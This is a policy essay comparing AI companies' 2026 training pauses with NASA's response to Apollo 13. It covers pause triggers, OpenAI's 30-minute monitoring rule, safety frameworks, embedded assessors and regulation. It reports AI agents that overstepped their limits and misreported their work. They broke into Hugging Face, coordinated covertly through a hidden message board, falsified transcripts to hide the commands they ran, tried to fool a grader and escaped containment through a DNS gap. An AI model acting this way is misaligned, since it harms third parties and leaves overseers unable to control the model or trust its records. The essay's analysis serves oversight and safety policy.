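No company appears to have withdrawn a released model because of one of these incidents. A government order led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, before the summer's disclosures.

Yet released models had taken part in some of the break-ins. Sol was involved at Hugging Face, and Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 in Anthropic's cases. If NASA had followed the same approach in 1970, it would have stopped testing oxygen tanks on the ground while crews kept flying with them.

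The companies had a better reason than that comparison suggests, because both had been testing versions of the models with weaker protections than customers get. Anthropic said the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that a product setup like Sol's, with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, could make attacks on computer infrastructure more than 100 times less likely.

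That figure is encouraging, but it comes from a test based on the same hacking exercise that had gone wrong, so it is much weaker evidence of how a model would behave during a different task. Anthropic's argument also did not apply very well to Mythos 5, because partners use that model without safeguards against hacking. At the end of August they still had access, and Anthropic was still developing safety practices for them.

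Withdrawing a product also costs a company income and may send its customers to a competitor. A short pause in training does less damage to the business, although OpenAI said its own caused considerable expense and delay. Nolan noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and did not want to slow down so much that customers left. The companies therefore had a financial reason to find the protections on released models convincing, but those protections were a real difference, so this does not prove that money decided the matter.

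### Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for all twelve pauses. Nolan described Anthropic as only the second of the leading AI companies to disclose a training pause, after OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI had therefore announced nothing comparable by 2 September.

Meta apparently had a reason to consider a pause, since ABC News listed it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had disclosed break-ins by their models. Meta may have repaired its test systems without stopping anything, or stopped something without saying so. Anthropic's pause in RL had lasted weeks before anyone outside the company heard about it, so the lack of an announcement from Google, Meta or xAI is weak evidence that they never paused.

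## What should trigger a pause

In April 1970, nobody at NASA had to argue for grounding Apollo. A tank had burst on the way to the Moon, and the next flight, six months away, could not launch until managers approved it. AI companies have a harder decision because their models are usually already running when something goes wrong, and the first sign of trouble may be a line in a log.

### The reversed default

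Each Apollo flight needed a separate decision to launch. If managers disagreed, lacked information or did nothing, the rocket stayed on the ground. But a training run or a released AI model keeps running until somebody stops it.

Cortright's board took eight weeks to find the cause of the fire, and no crew was in danger during that time. But if OpenAI's staff studied a misbehaving model for eight weeks without stopping it, the model would have eight more weeks to misbehave. Something similar happened over a shorter period in July 2026, when OpenAI let its hacking tests resume after a repair and the agents were back on the internet within days.

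Faults in a running system are also easier to overlook. Before a launch, someone must ask at scheduled reviews whether the spacecraft is fit to fly, but nobody has to ask this about a model that is already running. According to Fortune, OpenAI said the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had worked together through a hidden message board for months beforehand.

Stopping a released model takes away a service people already use, which postponing Apollo 14 did not. Whoever orders the stop has to justify that visible loss by citing a harm that may never happen, so there is good reason to agree in advance on what should trigger a pause.

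The contrast has limits. A company must still decide to release a new model or begin a large training run, and doing nothing is safe at those moments, as it was for NASA. The Apollo default also didn't protect the crew of Apollo 13, since the managers approved tank 2 despite its trouble on the launch pad. They were supposed to need a reason to fly, but with the launch less than two weeks away, they seem to have required a reason to delay instead.

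### Four possible triggers

A company could pause after harm, after a near miss, when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when it fails a safety test before release. OpenAI provided an example of each between July and September 2026.

OpenAI stopped several activities after the Hugging Face break-in did harm. Hardly anyone would object to harm as a trigger, but it works only after somebody has suffered, and only if the company finds out. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. The amount of damage also depends a good deal on luck, so a company that waits for harm may not pause until after several equally dangerous failures.

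Apollo 13 was a near miss, and so was OpenAI's incident of 20 September, which apparently damaged nothing but still led the company to pause training of its most capable models. Near misses let a company learn without victims, but they are much harder to recognise in software than in a spacecraft. OpenAI described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Sol reused an access token, a kind of password, that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. The institute counted these actions as unsanctioned, but noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. Testers need to write down the limits before they start, or people will argue afterwards about whether the model crossed one.

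OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August, although the model had caused no incident. It acted because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, a lower bar than showing that the model had it. Later tests supported this caution. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that V8's developers did not know about.

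GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in safety tests before its release, and OpenAI held it back. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a NASA prelaunch check, since the company already has to decide whether to release the model and can decline. But staff may have been running the model for weeks by then, and the company chooses both the test and the pass mark.

No single trigger would have covered all these cases. A company that waited for incidents would have had no reason to restrict Astra. Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in although OpenAI had rated its hacking ability one level below Critical, so a company that relied on the Critical threshold would have had no reason to stop it. Anthropic's delay in November fits none of the four triggers, so companies should also be able to pause for reasons that are not on a list.

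### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Companies write capability thresholds into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI mainly needs safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, but if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs them during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

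A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the help of tools, it "can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one specially protected against attack. A model is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a general goal.

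The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written that standard, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, Axios reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

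OpenAI's August pause let some of the work on Astra continue, and the company restarted its largest planned RL run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in one post that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI can defend this under the framework, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and it had spent August strengthening them. Even so, an instruction to halt development never led to a complete halt, and OpenAI itself judged when it had done enough.

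The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. "Severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far more than the Hugging Face break-in caused.

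### What Anthropic and Google promise

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* made a broader promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had an exception, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic later widened it to let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

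Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued there that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

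The new version still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions match theirs.

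This leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That is arguably the most likely situation, and Anthropic has not promised to wait if it happens.

Anthropic remains free to pause, as it clarified in April (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That summer, Anthropic stopped some of its tests and training after finding break-ins. Williams and Freund, who had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, were therefore too pessimistic, at least about short and partial pauses. But neither of the two commitments required Anthropic to stop, and outsiders cannot count on it continuing to do more than it has promised.

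Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an internal body to approve the remaining risk before the release of any Google DeepMind model that reaches a level of dangerous ability Google calls a Critical Capability Level. If that ability is speeding up AI research, Google also needs this approval before high-risk internal use. It does not need approval to train the model further. Further development does depend on adequate security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Google can decide that its existing security is enough.

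| Framework | Trigger | What must stop or wait | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches the Critical level | Further development | OpenAI specifies suitable safeguards |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | The model's abilities outrun the safeguards | Training and release | A rival passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A model that could automate research, plus a clear lead or careful rivals | Development and release | Anthropic loses its lead, or a rival is careless |
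| Google, April 2026 | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Release and, for AI research ability, high-risk internal use | Google judges the remaining risk acceptable |

All these triggers depend on what a model is able to do. For a model that is already misbehaving, OpenAI wrote a separate rule.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced the rule on 18 August 2026. Automated detectors monitor a model's internal activity at every step as it writes, and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough AI investigators. These check the model's actions and reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

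If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and whenever Astra uses tools. The monitoring takes a considerable amount of computing power, about a fifth as much as the activity being monitored.

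The rule restores something like the Apollo default. Staff have to prove that the alarm is false to continue a run, but they can stop it without proving that it is dangerous. If they are still arguing when the half hour runs out, the run should stop. The rule is much narrower than a grounding because it stops only one of the company's activities.

It got a hard test about a month later. On 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model trying to answer a question found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns internet names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody halted the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

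The alarm worked well, but the process for stopping the run did not. If the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule, as an escape to the internet presumably was, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, just as the launch team in 1970 relied on heater switches that Beech had never tested under load. A company that relies on an automatic shutdown should test it on live training runs before an incident occurs.

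Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident were not enough. The company then separately decided to pause its most capable models. The first stop limited what one run could do, and the wider pause gave engineers time to look for the same weakness elsewhere.

### The case against low triggers

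A trigger can be too sensitive. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safety checks might stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 test runs. Suppose a monitor caught all six but also flagged one in every thousand harmless runs. It would raise about 141 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 25 would be real. If every alarm stopped all training, the company would get little training done, and staff would soon learn to ignore alarms.

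People may also stop reporting problems if a report can trigger a pause. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. An engineer who notices something odd may feel the same way if mentioning it will halt a colleague's work. Disclosure is slow even without this problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes one late disclosure, after which OpenAI said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

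The trouble with Apollo 13's oxygen tank 2 on the launch pad was a warning, but no rule required NASA to stop. NASA had time to replace the shelf that held the tank. A rule to replace any critical part with an unexplained fault might have seemed fussy in March 1970, but it could have saved the mission.

Apollo managers thought the loose fill tube explained the oxygen tank's fault, so a rule to pause for unexplained faults would not have kept the tank from flying. The rule would also have needed to require proof of the explanation. OpenAI's requirement that staff "conclusively" show an alarm to be false does this, at least on paper.

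It is also easy to identify the warning that mattered after the tank has burst. With a low threshold for acting in March 1970, NASA would have had to replace one shelf and lose about two days. This supports replacing suspect parts readily, but it offers little guidance on whether to ground a whole programme on weak evidence. NASA's own remedy after the accident was milder still, with better reviews of malfunctioning parts but no automatic stop.

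A sensible company would therefore make small stops on weak evidence and large ones only on strong evidence. A doubtful alarm could stop one run for half an hour. A confirmed escape should stop every run in the same environment, and a second escape after a supposed repair is a good reason to stop training the most capable models. If each false alarm stopped only one run for half an hour, 141 of them in 141,006 runs would be just a nuisance. Automated alerts also ease the reporting problem, because nobody has to volunteer the first sign of trouble.

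### Whether sibling models share a fault

After a confirmed incident, a company has to decide how many models to stop. Copies of one AI model share its faults, as the later Apollo spacecraft shared the faulty tank design. The right response is less clear for sibling models, which the company builds with similar data and methods.

A fault in the environment should pause every run that shares that environment. Any model capable of finding the DNS gap could have used it, so OpenAI needed to stop every run behind the same filter until engineers had closed the gap.

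Other models may or may not share a fault in one model's behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test and planted honeypots in them, tempting targets that show whether a model will attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual protections, Sol went after the honeypots in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original exercise, while Astra never did. On that evidence, stopping Astra because of what Sol had done would have been a mistake.

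But the improvement did not last. GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, acted beyond its tasks in internal tests within weeks of Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported sandbox escapes at Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. A likely common cause is training that rewards a model for finishing the task, and penalties for escaping may not be enough to correct this. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that training had already penalised such behaviour in the model that escaped in September.

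A company should therefore assume that sibling models have the fault until they pass a test designed to reveal it, and then resume them one at a time. OpenAI treated its other models as suspect in September, when it paused all its most capable models after one research model escaped. Testing a sibling is much quicker than redesigning an oxygen tank, but the result is less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and behave well only during it.

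## Who investigates an AI incident and who can order a pause

In 2026, the company that built a suspect model usually decided whether it had passed its tests and could run again. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI looked for the cause, chose what to change, made the repairs and decided when to resume. Anthropic did the same after it found break-ins in the records of its own tests.

NASA also kept all four jobs inside one agency, but it gave them to different people and published the review board's recommendations before Apollo's managers had settled on a repair. Congress could also question NASA's leaders and cut their budget. An AI company has much more freedom to keep an investigation private.

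It is hard to tell who at OpenAI held each job in July. In its August account, OpenAI promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". The existing rules were presumably unclear on these points.

OpenAI had a body a little like Cortright's board. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI (2026) said in July that the committee was overseeing the review of the break-in. The committee can also halt a release, under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. But OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so that power would not have stopped the model.

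### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine part of the incident. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account. METR took no fee, though OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

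The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices in late July. In their drafts, they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, so OpenAI invited them back twice in August and gave them fuller records. In total, they had six days on site, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Of 30 agents picked at random by the investigators, nine had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through another agent.

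METR also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI gave more weight to the agents' search for solutions online. This difference affects how to fix the problem, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have an answer and are trying to fool the grader.

Some of the evidence was suspect. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they actually ran, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Cortright's board also relied on records of an event it could not observe, but the oxygen tank it was investigating could not alter its pressure readings. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes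 as often unreliable.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the first signs of trouble in May and the six days after 13 July, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The inquiry also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned repairs. METR could therefore explain what the agents did at Hugging Face, but not why their training had made them so persistent, why the May warning never reached the right people, or whether the repairs would work.

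The public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of those questions. For example, OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This matters because better monitoring was a large part of the argument for resuming work. METR did not check the claim, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security company CrowdStrike helped to confirm key findings and identify improvements, but it did so as OpenAI's adviser.

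OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. The company allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that, apart from cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

A footnote in the report is more worrying. In it, METR's investigators acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing this, but it is a serious weakness of any inquiry by invitation. Working for NASA had its own drawbacks for Cortright, but he did not need Apollo's managers to invite him back.

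The Decoder reports that METR asked AI companies to keep systematic records of these incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. The House science committee met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Hugging Face on 15 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Like the committees that questioned Paine in 1970, the committee can ask for explanations but cannot halt anything on its own.

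### What outside assessors can see and publish

An inquiry after the fact comes too late to prevent the incident, so both companies have begun to let outside assessors work in their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. (Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation and has nothing to do with the Moon programme.)

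In September, Amodei promised assessors "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The companies then announced rather different arrangements.

Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto the findings METR publishes, but it can remove sensitive information that falls into categories set in advance. EconoTimes points out that Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories.

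This is an improvement, at least formally. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have blocked METR's review altogether under earlier terms. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only one internal report.

METR could share a smaller part of the evidence it saw when it had more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still list the important evidence it was not able to discuss.

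METR reports that Anthropic made the redactions to avoid giving competitors confidential details that could speed them up. In 1970, Paine sent the full Apollo 13 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A description of how a company trains its models could help a rival far more than an explanation of an oxygen fire. Anthropic's reason is therefore fair, but readers have to trust METR about the redacted material, whereas readers of Cortright's report could check the evidence.

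Tests of an AI model are also harder to repeat than tests of Apollo's heater switches were. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said at a conference, according to EconoTimes, that repeating them may require the model's weights, which companies guard closely.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives the terms for METR and for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

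| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, using much the same tools as Anthropic's risk staff | Anthropic decides what belongs in the redaction categories |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | It needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff tell it |
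| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The limit on Transluce would matter a great deal after another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, because an internal model caused most of that one. If Transluce found a similar danger, it could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its full report, but it could not publish the finding. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

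The limits on talking to staff are just as important. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

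That could keep assessors from the information they most need. Before Apollo 13's launch, and again at OpenAI in July, some people knew of a warning sign that the decision-makers had not heard about. An assessor who could talk freely to staff might have learned of either problem in casual conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right, but the programme still gives outsiders more than they had in July.

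*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but makes less sense for a finding that the company restarted a run too early, because the public would learn of it too late to object.

Anthropic likens its arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can restrict what the bank does, while METR can only report. Anthropic has said it will propose by 15 December how governments could support such assessors. For now, assessors help find the cause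 of an incident, and the companies still choose the repair and the restart date.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

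The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider cannot tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Companies need rules about confidential information, even for people talking to an approved assessor, and a researcher could break those rules with good intentions. But OpenAI judged a dispute to which it was a party. Whatever the three did, an employee who now notices something odd in a training run may hesitate to mention it to METR.

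California law may not help that employee much. SB 53 protects certain AI workers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it does not include private assessors such as METR among those recipients. If assessors do part of a regulator's job, the law should protect people who talk to them.

### Duties to report and powers to stop

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

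Such a deadline would have changed little after the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI disclosed its part two days after its alarm. A report in late May could have been much more useful, but the law probably would not have required one. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical incident if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in May or July. The falsified transcripts might have met the second test, but a company's lawyers could easily argue otherwise.

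The federal position was even less clear. The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told US authorities about the break-in, and the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face, the victim, had reported it to law enforcement.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). This legal requirement reduces the problem METR described, because a company could not stop the audits after a harsh report.

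These state laws mainly produce information that officials can use to embarrass or fine a company. The laws do not set up an authority that can order a pause in a training run and decide when it can resume.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to examine general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems.

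The Commission may have trouble using those powers on this kind of incident because the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests that went wrong, according to The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. The argument is fairly good for OpenAI's unreleased research model but weaker for Sol, which OpenAI had already released when Sol's agents took part in the break-in.

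Even if the Commission wins that argument, its main way of stopping a model would be to keep it off the European market. Most of the 2026 pauses affected only training or internal use. A market ban would not directly stop an experiment on a computer in the United States, though the threat of losing European customers could persuade a company to do so.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligent systems and some of their forerunners, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. NASA stopped one kind of flight after an accident and meant to resume, whereas the bill would stop much of the field without waiting for an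 accident and make part of the stop permanent. A narrower law could let an agency halt a particular activity after a serious incident and approve its restart.

Either law would probably need President Trump's signature, and Trump has refused to slow AI down. A government with the legal power to order a pause may still decide not to use it.

### How the US government took two models offline

The US government has stopped released AI models once. In June, its order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Fable 5 was available worldwide again in less than three weeks.

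The government acted under export controls, which limit the technology that can go to other countries and their citizens. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. That is probably why the order was based on people's nationality and not on the kind of work they did with the models.

The government apparently gave the order because it was worried about people misusing Fable 5, not in response to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Claude had broken into outside systems during tests that spring, but Anthropic did not discover this until 23 July, so the break-ins cannot have been the reason for the order.

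The case shows that a government can quickly take a frontier model away from its users, even without a law written for AI incidents. It also shows that an existing law can be a poor fit for such incidents. An order based on nationality would leave an American criminal free to misuse the model, and this one ended up cutting off every law-abiding customer. Such an order would also do little about a model that escapes while American staff are testing it. When that kind of danger came to light in July, the companies decided for themselves what to stop.

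### The cost of stopping alone

NASA had landed astronauts on the Moon twice before Apollo 13, and the Soviet Union had not landed anyone. The United States had already won the race, so a two-month delay could not change the result. OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing with each other and with Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese companies. A company that pauses alone may lose customers, researchers and investors to a rival that continues, and that rival may be less careful.

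Apollo 13 is therefore weak evidence that an organisation will stop in the middle of a race. The cabin fire of January 1967 is better evidence, because NASA then flew no crews until October 1968, although it was still trying to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. The Soviet programme also stopped flying crews for about a year and a half after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967, and the two sides had no agreement to stop.

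NASA had a strong reason to stop and fix its spacecraft. A spacecraft that killed its crew would also fail to reach the Moon, so fixing it was part of winning. When an AI company has an incident, the harm can fall on someone else. The Hugging Face break-in damaged Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI could have kept training if it had cared only about staying ahead. OpenAI's pause is more impressive for that reason, but the same lack of incentive is a reason not to rely on every company pausing.

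OpenAI kept selling its products throughout its 11-day pause in September, so companies can evidently tolerate short pauses. Competition becomes a serious problem when a repair takes months and the company cannot tell whether its rivals have the same fault.

Companies could agree to pause together, but US antitrust law makes that risky. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements tend to raise prices and protect established firms. An agreement to delay new models can look very similar, whatever its purpose, and an antitrust suit has already challenged coordinated slowing. Two companies can each decide to pause after reading about the same incident, but they face much more legal risk if they first agree on the dates.

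The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for government help, which would address part of this problem. Congress could exempt safety pauses from antitrust law, or a regulator could order all the companies to stop, so they would not need a private agreement. President Trump's position makes both unlikely for now.

A joint pause would also need a way to check that everyone had stopped. A training run is harder to spot than a rocket launch because it looks much like any other work in a data centre. In the September essay that SE Gyges quotes, Amodei called embedded assessors "the key step for verifiability" of promises to slow down. Assessors who can see only one training run, or who cannot read internal messages, would struggle to assure rivals that a company had stopped.

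### Who should decide

The argument for letting companies decide is that they know the system and can act at once. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape. No government office could have understood the problem and ordered a stop that quickly. But the company loses money throughout a pause, so it has a reason to accept weak evidence that the danger is over.

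A government does not lose sales during a pause, and it can bind every company at once, including the careless ones. But it may know too little to make a precise order, as the June suspension suggests, or may want its own country's companies to win. When Paine postponed Apollo 14, he could draw on the knowledge of spacecraft his agency had built up over a decade. A new regulator would have to hire people with comparable knowledge of AI, probably from the companies it regulated.

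Joint decisions would remove the advantage of carrying on while others stop. But they would be slow, and a group of leading companies could use safety as an excuse to hold back newcomers. If the group included only American companies, it would do nothing about a rival in China.

Who should be in charge depends on the decision. The company itself has to stop a suspicious run, because waiting for permission would let the damage continue. Finding the cause of a serious incident should involve investigators whom the company cannot limit to dates it chooses. Resuming is less urgent than stopping, so someone outside the company has time to review the evidence first, at least after a confirmed escape or a break-in at another organisation.

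Apollo 13 is a better precedent for separating the investigation from the repair than for giving outsiders a veto over restarting an AI system. NASA separated the two jobs, but nobody outside the agency had to approve Apollo 14. The case for an outside veto is that the head of an AI company has competitors to worry about, whereas Thomas Paine, NASA's administrator, ran a public agency that had already won the race to the Moon.

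## How long a pause should last and what should end it

Whoever approves a restart, inside or outside the company, needs to know what would justify it. The simplest answer is a set date for the pause to end. The alternative is a condition, such as a repair passing its tests, but then nobody can say at the start exactly how long the pause will last.

### A date or a condition

The best-known call for an AI pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* quotes its request for a pause of "at least 6 months" in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Anthropic waits a fixed 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

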